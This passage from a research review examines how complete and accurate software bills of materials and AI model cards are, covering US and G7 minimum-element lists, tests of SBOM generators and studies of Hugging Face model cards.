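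Tools and habits probably mattered too. One plug-in that generates SBOMs during Java builds produced 13,527 of the 13,687 CycloneDX files that Gamage and colleagues collected. Maven Central already requires developers to upload source code, documentation, checksums and signatures with a release, so adding one more file takes little effort. The 2024 releases also came from only 320 organisations, including the Apache foundation, which maintains many Java packages. A few decisions by organisations as large as Apache could explain much of the rise.

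The executive order was not specific to Java, so other programming languages offer a rough comparison. Xiao and colleagues manually examined more than 1,000 projects in the package systems for Rust, Go, Python, C/C++ and JavaScript and found none whose developers had released an SBOM. Among 377,000 C and C++ projects on GitHub, they knew of four with SBOMs. If the order had been the main cause of the rise in Java, some of these languages should have shown a similar rise. The contrast depends partly on where researchers look, because half of the 620 files that Novikov and colleagues collected came from Go repositories. It still suggests that the order alone did not get developers to publish SBOMs.

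### What the files contain

Most studies of SBOM quality test the software that generates SBOMs. Researchers run a generator on someone else's code and check the output. A missing field is therefore usually caused by the tool, and these studies provide little evidence of what companies would choose to disclose.

In an early test, *Are SBOMs good enough for government work?* (2023), Chainguard, which sells software security products, ran four SBOM generators on popular container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. It checked about 3,000 SBOMs and found that only 1% contained all the required fields. The best tool reached 3%. The main missing field was the supplier name. The tools have since changed, so these results are out of date.

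The supplier field was still missing three years later. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) collected SBOMs from GitHub's built-in generator for 1,000 popular repositories in each of ten languages. None of the 10,000 files met the 2021 minimum, because the generator never fills in a supplier. But every file had component names, identifiers, dependency relationships, an author and a timestamp. The share of SBOMs that gave a version for every top-level dependency was 98.8% in Swift, 41.4% in Java and 29.9% in Python.

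A conformance rate of 0% therefore describes files that were mostly complete. The score is all-or-nothing, so an SBOM with six of the seven fields counts the same as an empty one. The average share of filled fields, by contrast, overstates completeness. Bhuiyan and colleagues found versions for 100% of the transitive dependencies in the files, but only because the generator leaves out everything beneath a component whose version it cannot determine. A reader could conclude that such a component has no dependencies, a confusion that Commerce's rule about marking unknowns was supposed to prevent.

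Part of the problem is the supplier field itself. Google's Guava library has an obvious supplier, but a small library written by several volunteers may not. Chainguard called "supplier" an ambiguous and little-used term in open-source software, and suggested dropping the requirement as one option. Wang and colleagues checked 660 packages by hand and could verify a supplier for only 513.

Wang and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of SBOM generators. They applied six tools to 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions in October 2025, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. All six tools filled in every field that the SPDX or CycloneDX format requires, which the researchers call an "illusion of completeness". The tools did much worse on the government's fields, and their lists of the packages in a program rarely matched.

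| Main language | Average agreement between two tools, 2024 | Average agreement between two tools, 2025 | Average agreement of a tool with its own earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 7.8% | 6.8% | 51.6% |
| Java | 12.8% | 8.7% | 52.6% |
| Python | 10.1% | 8.4% | 47.0% |

Agreement here means the number of matching packages divided by the length of the longer list. A tool that lists only direct dependencies will therefore disagree with one that also lists transitive dependencies, even if neither makes a mistake. The matching rule can also matter. Two of the tools agreed on 76% of C/C++ packages when only the names had to match, but on under 3% with a slightly stricter rule, though most pairs changed much less. The low figures thus overstate how often the tools are wrong, but even the best tool found only 58.5% of the packages in 100 Python projects that the researchers checked by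 hand.

A filled field can also be wrong. Microsoft's generator entered a supplier for 62% of the packages it listed in Python projects. In the hand-checked projects, fewer than 10% of its supplier entries were right, even for packages it had identified correctly. A conformance checker that only looks for text in the field would rate this tool above GitHub's, which leaves the field blank. But a hospital trying to contact the maker of a faulty component may be better off with a blank than with a wrong name.

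Many of these disagreements stem from a gap in the 2021 list, which never settled what counts as a component. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) found that official definitions conflict. On their reading, code that a program loads while running counts as a component for Germany's cybersecurity agency but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. There is therefore no agreed total against which to measure an SBOM's completeness. They also tested five SBOM generators in six programming languages. The tools were good at finding components that a project declares through a package manager, the software that downloads and updates them. They missed almost everything added while the program is being built or run, and no tool covered every route.

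### Separating tool faults from producers' choices

The study by Xiao and colleagues comes closest to measuring what producers do, because it covers SBOMs that Java developers released themselves on Maven Central. Xiao and colleagues unpacked the released code of 25,882 packages and compared its actual dependencies with those listed in the SBOM. At least one direct dependency was missing from 7,907 SBOMs (31%), which lacked about six on average, and 19,404 SBOMs listed incorrect dependencies. Security tools that relied on the SBOMs would have overlooked 507 known vulnerabilities in the missing components.

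The 31% figure best fits the 2021 minimum. Xiao and colleagues also count an SBOM as non-compliant if it has any error in the second layer of dependencies, but Commerce's minimum covered only top-level dependencies, and Commerce asked customers to tolerate incidental errors.

Gamage and colleagues got a more favourable result from a similar source. In 82% of the CycloneDX files, the number of direct dependencies matched Maven Central's records. The results probably differ because those records and the SBOM generator both draw on what the developer declared, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared the SBOM with the code. Comparing it with the code is the harder test, and the one that matters to someone looking for a vulnerable component.

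Few of the errors look deliberate. Xiao and colleagues traced them to design flaws in the generators, misuse of them, and faulty project metadata. They reported the problems to 13 project maintainers, of whom seven acknowledged them and six had already corrected their latest SBOMs. The sample is small, but the response fits developers who had trusted a tool without checking its output.

Producers do make some choices that no tool can correct, including whether to release an SBOM at all. On GitHub, they can switch off the dependency graph, which GitHub uses to generate SBOMs, and Bhuiyan and colleagues had to skip the repositories whose owners had done so. Developers also often leave versions unspecified. In Wang and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 74% of the packages had no explicit version, so a generator could only leave the field blank or guess.

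### What the federal rules can take credit for

A fair test of the federal policy would follow companies that sell software to the government and similar companies that do not, starting before May 2021. No published study seems to have done this. Without one, the policy's effect can't be separated from other plausible causes of the rise on Maven Central, including Log4Shell, the plug-in and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022.

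The order and the list probably helped. They gave developers a shared definition of an adequate SBOM, and toolmakers built checkers around it, including the one Chainguard used. But five years after the list was published, GitHub still did not fill in the first of the seven fields, and agreement between tools did not improve in the year between the two rounds of Wang and colleagues' study. The order and the list may therefore have set a floor for whether an SBOM exists, but only a weak one for whether it is complete or accurate.

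There is little sign that the 2021 minimum became a ceiling. Only 25 of the sampled Maven Central releases before 2022 had an SBOM, so hardly anyone was in a position to cut back. This matches the worked example above, where a short list does least harm if firms were disclosing little to begin with. SBOMs also regularly contain items that the minimum leaves out. Novikov and colleagues found licence information in 78% of their SBOMs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one generator filled in copyright notices, which the list does not mention, for 84% of packages on average, but never filled in a supplier. The contents of an SBOM seem to depend more on what a program can easily look up than on the government's list. However, this evidence comes mostly from open-source code, and a commercial supplier with lawyers and trade secrets might treat the seven fields as a limit.

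The rescission of January 2026 could provide a second test, since suppliers that had been responding to federal pressure could then relax. No published figures yet show what they did. ABI Research has only forecast the effect on companies that sell SBOM products, and the studies published since the rescission examine SBOM generators.

Even good figures would be hard to interpret. OMB withdrew the attestation requirement but left agencies free to ask for SBOMs, so the change in the rules would not directly cause a fall in SBOMs. In June 2025 Trump had already cancelled the plan to write the attestation into procurement rules, so some companies may have adjusted before OMB withdrew its memoranda. The EU Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty applies from December 2027, so companies that sell in Europe have reason to keep producing SBOMs whatever the US rules are.

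## Who writes minimum lists, what is left out, and do the lists grow?

In July 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 list that these studies used as a yardstick, six months after OMB had withdrawn the memorandum that promised a replacement. Two months earlier, the G7 countries had agreed on a separate list for AI systems. CISA also published a draft and invited comments, so readers can see which requests changed its list.

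### From seven fields to seventeen

OMB announced in September 2022 that CISA would write a successor to the 2021 list. The draft, CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), appeared in August 2025 with 11 data fields. The final version has 17. CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and 15 agencies from 13 other countries.

| Fields | 2021 list | Draft, August 2025 | Final list, July 2026 |
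|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven, some renamed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Component licence | Recommended only | 1 | 1 |
| Component hash | Recommended only | 1 | 2 (the value and the algorithm) |
| Stage at which the SBOM tool ran | Recommended only | 1 | 1 |
| Name of the SBOM tool | None | 1 | 1 |
| Tool version, SBOM version, format name, format version, author's signature | None | None | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 17 |

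The count overstates the growth. Seven of the ten new fields describe the SBOM file itself, and a program can fill in most of those without knowing anything about the software. Only the licence and the hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file) say more about the components. Commerce had already recommended both in 2021, and most of the SBOMs that Novikov and colleagues collected contained licences. The list therefore grew partly by adding recommended items that some authors already supplied.

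The change in coverage matters more. The 2021 minimum covered only the components a program uses directly, but CISA now expects an SBOM to cover all components, including those inside other components. CISA explains that the old limit reflected what tools could do in 2021, not what buyers needed to know, and that better tools have since made full coverage feasible. It also writes that "there is no minimum depth", which is confusing next to a request for all components, and a reluctant supplier could cite that sentence to justify leaving out deeper ones.

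CISA also aimed the final version at any organisation that makes, buys or runs software, whereas the draft was for US federal agencies. That fits the loss of support from OMB, though the loss was smaller than it sounds. CISA's *Request for Comment on 2025 Minimum Elements* (2025) had already described the guidance as voluntary and noted that no statute, regulation or binding government-wide policy required agencies to obtain SBOMs. The list grew without a purchasing mandate, and its influence now comes mainly from buyers who choose to ask for it.

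### What the commenters could change

CISA asked the public whether it should remove any element. In its *Response to CISA SBOM Minimum Elements Draft* (2025), the SPDX Project, which maintains one of the two main SBOM formats, strongly recommended leaving licences out of the minimum. It argued that a mandatory field would burden authors who care mainly about security and would spread poor licence data. It also wanted the hash to be optional, as did BSA (2025), the trade association for enterprise software companies, which pointed out that a supplier would not know whether to hash a zipped archive or the files inside it. The security company CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment on 2025 Minimum Elements* (2025) objected to the field that records the stage at which the tool ran.

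CISA kept all three. CrowdStrike probably misread the draft. It thought the field would require data from before, during and after the build, but an author only has to name one stage. The objection about hashes was better founded, and CISA partly addressed it by specifying the hash of an executable file and letting authors without access to that file mark the value as unknown.

The licence objection had the most evidence. When Wang and colleagues checked SBOM generators against packages they had examined by hand, the generators got the licences right less than 20% of the time. CISA kept the field but changed its reason for including it. The draft said that a licence may affect the security of an agency's systems, while the final version says that licence data helps organisations manage the risk of copyright claims. That is a reasonable purpose, but the government did not create the list for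 it, and the field seems the weakest of the additions.

The commenters did better on definitions:

- The draft's "dependency relationship" field covered both components that a program includes and software from which it was "largely derived". BSA objected that this put two kinds of information in one field, and the final field covers only dependencies. SPDX had asked CISA only to delete the word "largely", which it found too subjective.
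- SPDX wanted one named producer for each component, because several producers might disagree about its name. The draft allowed several and the final version allows one.
- SPDX argued that any change to an SBOM should produce a new SBOM. The final list has a field for the SBOM's version and expects a new timestamp with each version.

CISA received more than these three responses, and other commenters may have asked for the same changes or for the opposite. But the pattern is plausible for a consultation, where an agency has to consider requests to shorten its list but can reject them. Under a unanimity rule, each objector could have removed an item.

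The 17 partner agencies are a harder test of the argument that consensus shortens lists, since they did have to put their names to the final version. CISA's list gained six fields between the draft, which it published alone, and the version with 17 partners, whereas in the simple model of unanimous drafting above, each extra party makes the list shorter. The added fields were easy to supply, which would help the partners agree. The partners were also agreeing to weaker wording. In the draft, authors "must" flag missing dependencies and SBOM systems "must" be compatible with each other, and in the final version both became "should". SPDX had instead asked for a document that sorted every item into "optional" or "must".

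By contrast, the final version of a binding US rule on connected vehicles required less than the proposal. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department proposed that importers and carmakers submit a software or hardware bill of materials with their annual declarations. After comments about the sensitivity of the information, the final rule, in force since March 2025, dropped the submission and narrowed the definition of a software bill of materials (SBOM). Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep supporting documents, which may include an SBOM, in case the department asks for them. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that drafters can lengthen a voluntary list more easily than a binding one.

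### Unknown or withheld

In 2021, the US Department of Commerce told people writing a software bill of materials (SBOM) to mark what they did not know. Suppliers and buyers both found this ambiguous, according to CISA's explanation in the 2025 draft. Some suppliers knew exactly what was in their software but did not want to reveal it, and wanted customers to know they were withholding it. Some buyers could not tell whether a company further up the supply chain lacked information or was refusing to share it.

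CISA therefore now says that an SBOM author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. In Grossman's example of a seller of apples, this would tell a buyer whether the seller hasn't counted the apples or prefers not to give the number. The buyer can then press a seller who is withholding the number and worry about the competence of one who doesn't know it. CISA adds that authors should have a process for handling questions about withheld security information, and that buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential component data is withheld.

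Besides using "must", the draft was stricter in telling readers to assume that any SBOM was incomplete unless it said otherwise. BSA replied that this assumption made flagging unknowns redundant, and the final version omits the assumption. This is riskier for readers, who may now take a component's absence from an SBOM as proof that the product lacks it, even when the SBOM has gaps its author never mentioned.

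Software bills of materials (SBOMs) have rarely declared known unknowns so far. CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, lets an author declare whether a list of components is complete. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined the public SBOM files that Soeiro and colleagues had collected and found such a declaration in 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files, or 0.10%. SPDX, the other main format, had no way to declare a known unknown when the project wrote to CISA, although the project said it could add one.

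Early versions of the SPDX format had a similar rule, which required authors to say explicitly when a licence was unknown. Users found that these statements filled SBOMs with redundant data, so in newer versions a blank means that the author makes no claim. This is a good argument against having software write "unknown" in every empty field, since that would tell a reader no more than the blank did. It is a weaker argument against "withheld", which a program cannot fill in by default because someone has to have decided to hold the information back.

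### Can recipients expect accurate data?

The 2021 document asked customers to tolerate honest mistakes. CISA replaced this with a request to accept updates and corrections, because it says better technology means "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", though it gives no figures. CISA also treats checks on accuracy and completeness as out of scope for the minimum elements, so an SBOM can meet every item on the list even if nobody has compared it with the software.

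Independent tests do not support the claim as a general statement. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, generators agreed with each other no more in 2025 than in 2024. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes several earlier tests with similar results, including one in which no tool produced complete and accurate SBOMs across varied projects.

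*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Boinot works at ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which is one of CISA's partners on the 2026 list. The test compared each tool's output with the projects' lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package that a project installs. The table gives the share of those packages that each tool listed, and how often it filled in some of the fields that CISA now expects.

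| Tool | Packages listed, JavaScript | Packages listed, Rust | Licence filled, JavaScript | Licence filled, Rust | Hash filled, JavaScript | Hash filled, Rust | Supplier filled, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 75.8% | 0% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 60.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The JavaScript figures are low partly because Syft and Trivy leave out many development dependencies, the packages used to build and test software but not to run it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 used for development. CISA's 2026 definition of a dependency is a component "necessary for the operation of the other", so Syft's list could be correct under that definition. Prado and colleagues prefer to count both kinds, because attackers have also targeted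 development tools.

Syft is inconsistent, though, leaving out development packages in that project but including them in two others that used different package managers. A reader with only the SBOM cannot easily tell which rule applied. Some of the disagreement between tools comes from the unsettled question of what an SBOM should include, so better programming alone would not remove it.

Other results were clearly inaccurate. When the team deleted the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, and cdxgen listed 3.2% of the packages in Rust projects. A buyer who reasoned as CISA hopes would conclude from an empty SBOM that the product had no known flaws.

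Published files have a related problem. Zięba-Kozarzewski found that 52.9% of 77,092 public SBOMs omitted the dependency relationships, one of the seven fields from 2021. One company's automated system had produced almost half of the files in bulk, and when those were excluded the share was 42.3%. The choice of generator explained a great deal of the variation, and the file format almost none. Many files on GitHub are old, so they don't show how the latest tools perform. Omitted relationships can mislead security systems that use them to work out whether a program can reach a flawed component, because some of these systems ignore the flaw if they find no path. In an illustration with 18 SBOMs, this reasoning suppressed 5 of 14 confirmed cases of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, including Log4Shell. Bhuiyan and colleagues conclude that missing versions force security tools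 either to report too many flaws or to ignore affected components.

Tools have improved in places, and a buyer whose supplier runs cdxgen on a project with lockfiles can expect a nearly full list of packages. In other cases, CISA's statement is much too broad, and it will lead buyers who believe it to check less. Prado and colleagues tested versions of the tools that predate the final list, so toolmakers may since have added the new fields. But CISA bases its argument on improvements that it says had already happened.

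### Shorter and longer lists elsewhere

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers but requires less than CISA's list. An SBOM under the Act must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, the same depth as the 2021 US minimum. The Act does not list a field for relationships between components, as Zięba-Kozarzewski notes. From December 2027, a manufacturer could meet the Act's SBOM requirement with one that falls well short of CISA's list. A department of the European Commission contributed to the CISA document, which carries a note that not all of its elements reflect EU law.

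National agencies have gone further than the Act. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets technical requirements for SBOMs in its guideline TR-03183-2, which is meant to help manufacturers prepare for the Act. Reichmann and colleagues interpret BSI's definition of a component as broader too. Guidelines from India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) cover hardware, cryptography and AI as well as software, and include a component's patch status and end-of-life date. CISA's list, which BSI and CERT-In both signed, includes neither item. Both agencies still maintain their own lists, so among regulators the joint list has worked as a floor.

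BSA told CISA that it strongly supported a single definition of an SBOM with the same required elements across governments. Suppliers with customers in Germany, India and the United States have reason to agree, even if the joint list is longer than some national ones, because they would otherwise have to deal with different lists. Large suppliers also have a reason to resist any agency that adds an item alone, which is one way a shared minimum could turn into a limit. With the medical device rule, however, the FDA recommended the 2021 baseline and added questions about support without waiting for anyone else.

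### The G7's fifty elements for AI

*A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) outlined the concept for the G7's AI list in June 2025. Government experts worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026, led jointly by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. The group reports that it settled the list by consensus in online and hybrid meetings, adding some groups of elements and removing others. The seven countries' agencies published the list in May 2026 in collaboration with the European Commission.

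| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the SBOM, timestamp, tool name |
| System | 9 | Components, data flow between them, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Hash of the model file, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin of the data, sensitivity, statistical properties |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, hardware |
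| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications |
| Performance | 2 | Security metrics, operational figures such as uptime |

The working group says that these elements add to the general SBOM minimum. As with CISA's list, the total overstates the amount of new information. Nine of the ten metadata elements are the same as CISA's, and many others cover the name, version, producer, identifier or licence of a system, model or dataset. A program can record such facts and a reader can check them. The harder elements, such as the origin of a dataset or a model's known weaknesses, are closer to the contents of a model card.

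The two lists also define dependency relationships differently, which matters to anyone who has to fill in both. The G7 text from May includes software that is "largely derived" from other software. CISA used that wording in its 2025 draft but removed it in July. CISA took part in both documents, so the difference is probably due to timing rather than a dispute.

Developers can fill in about ten of the G7 text's fifty elements with a link. For a model's training methods, the text gives the example of a link to documentation such as a model card, "if such information is present". A link can also supply the licence, the hardware inventory, the security policy and the record of known vulnerabilities. Links save developers from writing the same thing twice and keep the SBOM short. But a developer whose model card says nothing about training can still fill in the element, and a program that checks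 for a working link would count it as complete. The developer could also edit or delete the page later. One remedy would be to include a dated copy or a hash of the linked document, which the G7 text does not require.

### Autonomy and other omissions

The working group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions without a person. It agreed that autonomy matters for cybersecurity, increasingly so as companies deploy AI agents, because an attacker who takes over a system that can act alone may do more damage. It still left the element out, explaining that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

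This is the clearest sign in either document that the need for consensus shortened a list. The experts said that their governments might handle autonomy in different ways, not that it was unimportant or impossible to describe. That kind of objection removes an item when everyone has to agree. But it doesn't fully explain the omission, because the list includes whether a dataset contains personal or copyrighted material, and countries' laws on those subjects also differ a great deal. Autonomy may have been left out because describing its level needs a shared scale, and choosing one might have looked like writing a safety rule, whereas a developer can answer a question about personal data with a plain description. The group does not name anyone who objected.

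Other elements may include some information about autonomy. The description of data flow can cover the outside services a system calls and how several agents communicate, so a careful reader could infer that the system can, for example, send messages or place orders. A direct statement about autonomy would be more useful to buyers comparing products, and Morgan Lewis advises companies to watch the omission as the use of agents expands.

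The list has no element for energy use, for the computing power used in training, or for safety tests outside security, such as whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. These absences probably have a different cause. Cybersecurity agencies wrote the list, and they state that its purpose is to track vulnerabilities and reduce cybersecurity risks. Knowing how much electricity a training run used does not help a hospital find a compromised component. There is also no sign that the group considered these items, whereas it wrote a paragraph about autonomy.

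The scope was not strict, however. The list includes copyright status, a dataset's average and median values, and system uptime, which are only loosely connected to security. Safety test results would have fit at least as well, particularly as the model description already covers known limitations. The limited scope explains most of the omissions, but the group still made choices within it.

An omission due to scope does no harm if buyers treat the document as a security inventory and ask for safety tests elsewhere, but the list becomes a ceiling if purchasing departments use its fifty elements as their whole AI questionnaire. Morgan Lewis expects something like a first step in that direction, predicting that requests for AI SBOMs will become more common. The firm says that voluntary guidance of this kind often ends up in contracts, security questionnaires and insurance forms. It also sees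 overlap with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which might give companies a reason to fill in the elements without a mandate.

The participating agencies describe the list differently. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) congratulates the Italian and German agencies on "negotiating and adopting the minimum requirements", although the document itself says it creates no requirements. This partly supports Friedman's complaint that the G7 called a list of possible elements a minimum. A buyer who reads ANSSI's page could reasonably expect every element, even though the disclaimer could reasonably lead a supplier to leave out half of them. ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops, and the working group says it is open to expansion, but the group sets no date for a revision.

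### Starting from someone else's draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying a different way to develop standards for documenting AI models and datasets. In a pilot project announced in 2025, NIST writes a preliminary text with public input, called a "zero draft", then passes it to a standards organisation, whose members turn it into a standard by consensus. Documentation of models and datasets was among the first topics. A zero draft has no legal force, and any minimum list would come at the end of the process.

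The method could protect items that a committee would not have proposed. Once an item is in the text, somebody has to argue for taking it out, and a company may hesitate to argue in public against disclosing its training data. CISA's revision modestly supports this. All four subjects that the agency added in its 2025 draft remained in 2026, despite requests to drop three of them or make them optional. But an item in the first text can still be removed. The department's first text of the connected vehicle rule included the submission requirement, and companies persuaded the department to take it out by showing that disclosure would expose sensitive information. Developers of AI models are likely to say the same about their data.

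## How complete are model cards, and what makes them more complete?

Since Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a voluntary list for documenting AI models, researchers have counted what developers write in their cards, mostly on Hugging Face.

### From nine sections to a template

The original proposal lists nine sections for a model card: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are groups of people and conditions that may change how well a model works, such as lighting for a camera system. The quantitative analyses section gives test results for each factor and for combinations of factors, so a developer who has run only one overall test cannot complete it.

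Hugging Face turned the model card into a template, which *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) breaks down into 39 items. "Factors" is now one item under evaluation, "bias, risks and limitations" replaces ethical considerations, and new items cover environmental impact and getting started with the model. Hugging Face marks more than a dozen items as optional, including the model's research paper and its downstream uses.

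The other items are not strictly required. Hugging Face displays each model's README, the text file that introduces a project, under the label "Model Card" without checking its contents. A one-line README therefore gets the same label as a full card.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, looked at whether this promotion of model cards had worked. They turned the original proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 132 documents: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 model cards on GitHub, 28 company model cards, and 30 GitHub READMEs that never mention model cards. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the READMEs. The company cards scored highest on 11 questions and the GitHub model cards on eight.

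Calling a README a model card therefore seems to do little. The better results for companies and GitHub do not show that the list improved their documentation, because developers who choose to adopt a list are probably already keener on documentation. The researchers also found only 24 such cards on all of GitHub. Even with these included, for 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and under 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or measured it.

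### Hugging Face in 2022

In a much larger count from October 2022, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face (*What's documented in AI?*). That is 43%, although their text gives 44.2%. Models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers identified sections by searching headings and text for keywords, so a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

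| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

These percentages leave out models without a card. Only about 7% of all models on the site had a limitations section. The evaluation sections also tended to give a single result for a whole test set, which can hide errors that affect one group of people. Mitchell and colleagues designed the card to expose those errors.

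Most sections were becoming rarer. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by 0.28 percentage points a week, or nearly 15 points a year. The share with an evaluation section fell by 0.08 points a week, while the share with a training section rose by 0.23 points.

Either a ceiling effect or rapid growth of the site could produce a fall like this. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so about four-fifths of them were less than a year old. If new publishers wrote less detailed cards, the averages would fall even if no existing publisher cut back. The estimate adjusts for the type of model but not for who published it, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

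### What a score of 54 out of 100 measures

The more recent *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, from July 2026, covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used the OWASP GenAI Security Project's generator, which writes an AIBOM from a model's public page and scores the result. The mean score was 54.3 out of 100.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Examples of fields |
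|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | File format, serial number |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | Supplier, level of autonomy |
| Basic component details | 20 | 81.8% | Model name, licence |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | Datasets, limitations |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | Links to code and papers |

Every model scores 100% on the four required fields, whatever its publisher chose to document, because the generator fills them in whenever it writes a valid file. The fields are the file format's name and version, the file's serial number and the file's own version number. They add 20 points to every model's score. Before penalties for missing fields, the category averages add up to about 57 points, so these four fields make up more than a third of the typical score.

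The model-card fields depend much more on what the publisher wrote. Files named a dataset for 39.4% of models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every file had something in its description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description rather than a placeholder.

The generator probably caused some of the very low figures. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics were empty in every file. But Bhat and colleagues found intended uses in more than half of their documents, so it is hard to believe that the publishers of almost 98,000 models never described one. The generator may be unable to find this information, and the researchers acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The field for autonomy, an item that the G7 group left off its list, was also empty in every file,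 possibly for the same reason.

### Why the rates disagree

Studies from 2025 differ widely on how complete Hugging Face model cards are. In Kadasi and colleagues' study, four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. They marked each template item as fully covered, partly covered or missing, and the majority decided. For 96% of the models they found nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and for 68% nothing on training data. By contrast, *AI Transparency Atlas* reports some coverage of bias and fairness in about 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards, and of safety evaluation in about 65%.

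*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 18% had information on bias, 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence.

| Source | Models or documents | How the researchers judged them | Share covering limitations, bias or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Keyword search | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, mostly for popular or company models | One person answering yes or no | 35% (bias or ethics) |
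| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | Majority of four people | About 4% (bias, risks and limitations) |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Any mention counts | About 60% (bias and fairness) |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Whether the generator filled the field | 16.7% (technical limitations) |

The choice of models probably explains most of the gap. Kadasi and colleagues drew their 500 from 1,207 sentiment models, of which the top 100 received over 99.99% of the downloads. The other 400 had almost no users, so their publishers had little reason to document them. More than 90% of the cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* covered evaluation metrics, whereas even among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, only 47% had an evaluation section. Cards that complete probably came mostly from established developers.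 The researchers chose the cards to cover diverse types of model but did not explain their selection method.

Models with more than 100 downloads were also more likely to have a licence. In the AIBOM study, 73% of them had one, more than twice the share among all 159,000 models.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements, most of them drawn from published guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the training or test data, the process or the results. Four of the five praised cards contained a risk assessment, compared with two of the five for trending models. Ten cards are too few to measure the difference, but the coding method cannot explain it because it was the same for both groups.

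Completeness figures also depend on how each study measures them. *AI Transparency Atlas* counts a superficial mention as coverage, and a keyword search can match a word that has little to do with the topic. Studies differ on whether the total includes models without cards. Comparing 17.4% in 2022 with 60% in 2025 would therefore not show whether cards had improved.

These counts also don't measure whether the information is true. Kadasi and colleagues tried to check this by testing the models, and about 88% of those with a published score did worse than their cards reported. The researchers accuse the card writers of overstating performance. But almost none of the cards gave details of the test data, so the researchers had to use other datasets, and models often do worse on unfamiliar text. The result is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, though it does show that buyers should not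 expect the published score on their own data.

### Prompting developers while they work

Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that model cards neglect ethics partly because the original proposal treated it vaguely, near the end of the document. If so, it might help to explain to writers, at the right moment, what belongs in the ethics section. Bhat and colleagues had already tested a similar approach.

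They built DocML, an add-on for the computational notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. A side panel lists the sections of the model card. When the user points at a section's title, a short description appears, and links lead to good examples from other cards. DocML also flags empty sections before the user exports the card. The user can link each section to the code it describes, so that whoever updates one can find the other, a feature the researchers call traceability.

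The researchers randomly gave DocML to eight of 16 participants, all of whom had previously shared a model. Both groups learned about model cards beforehand. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

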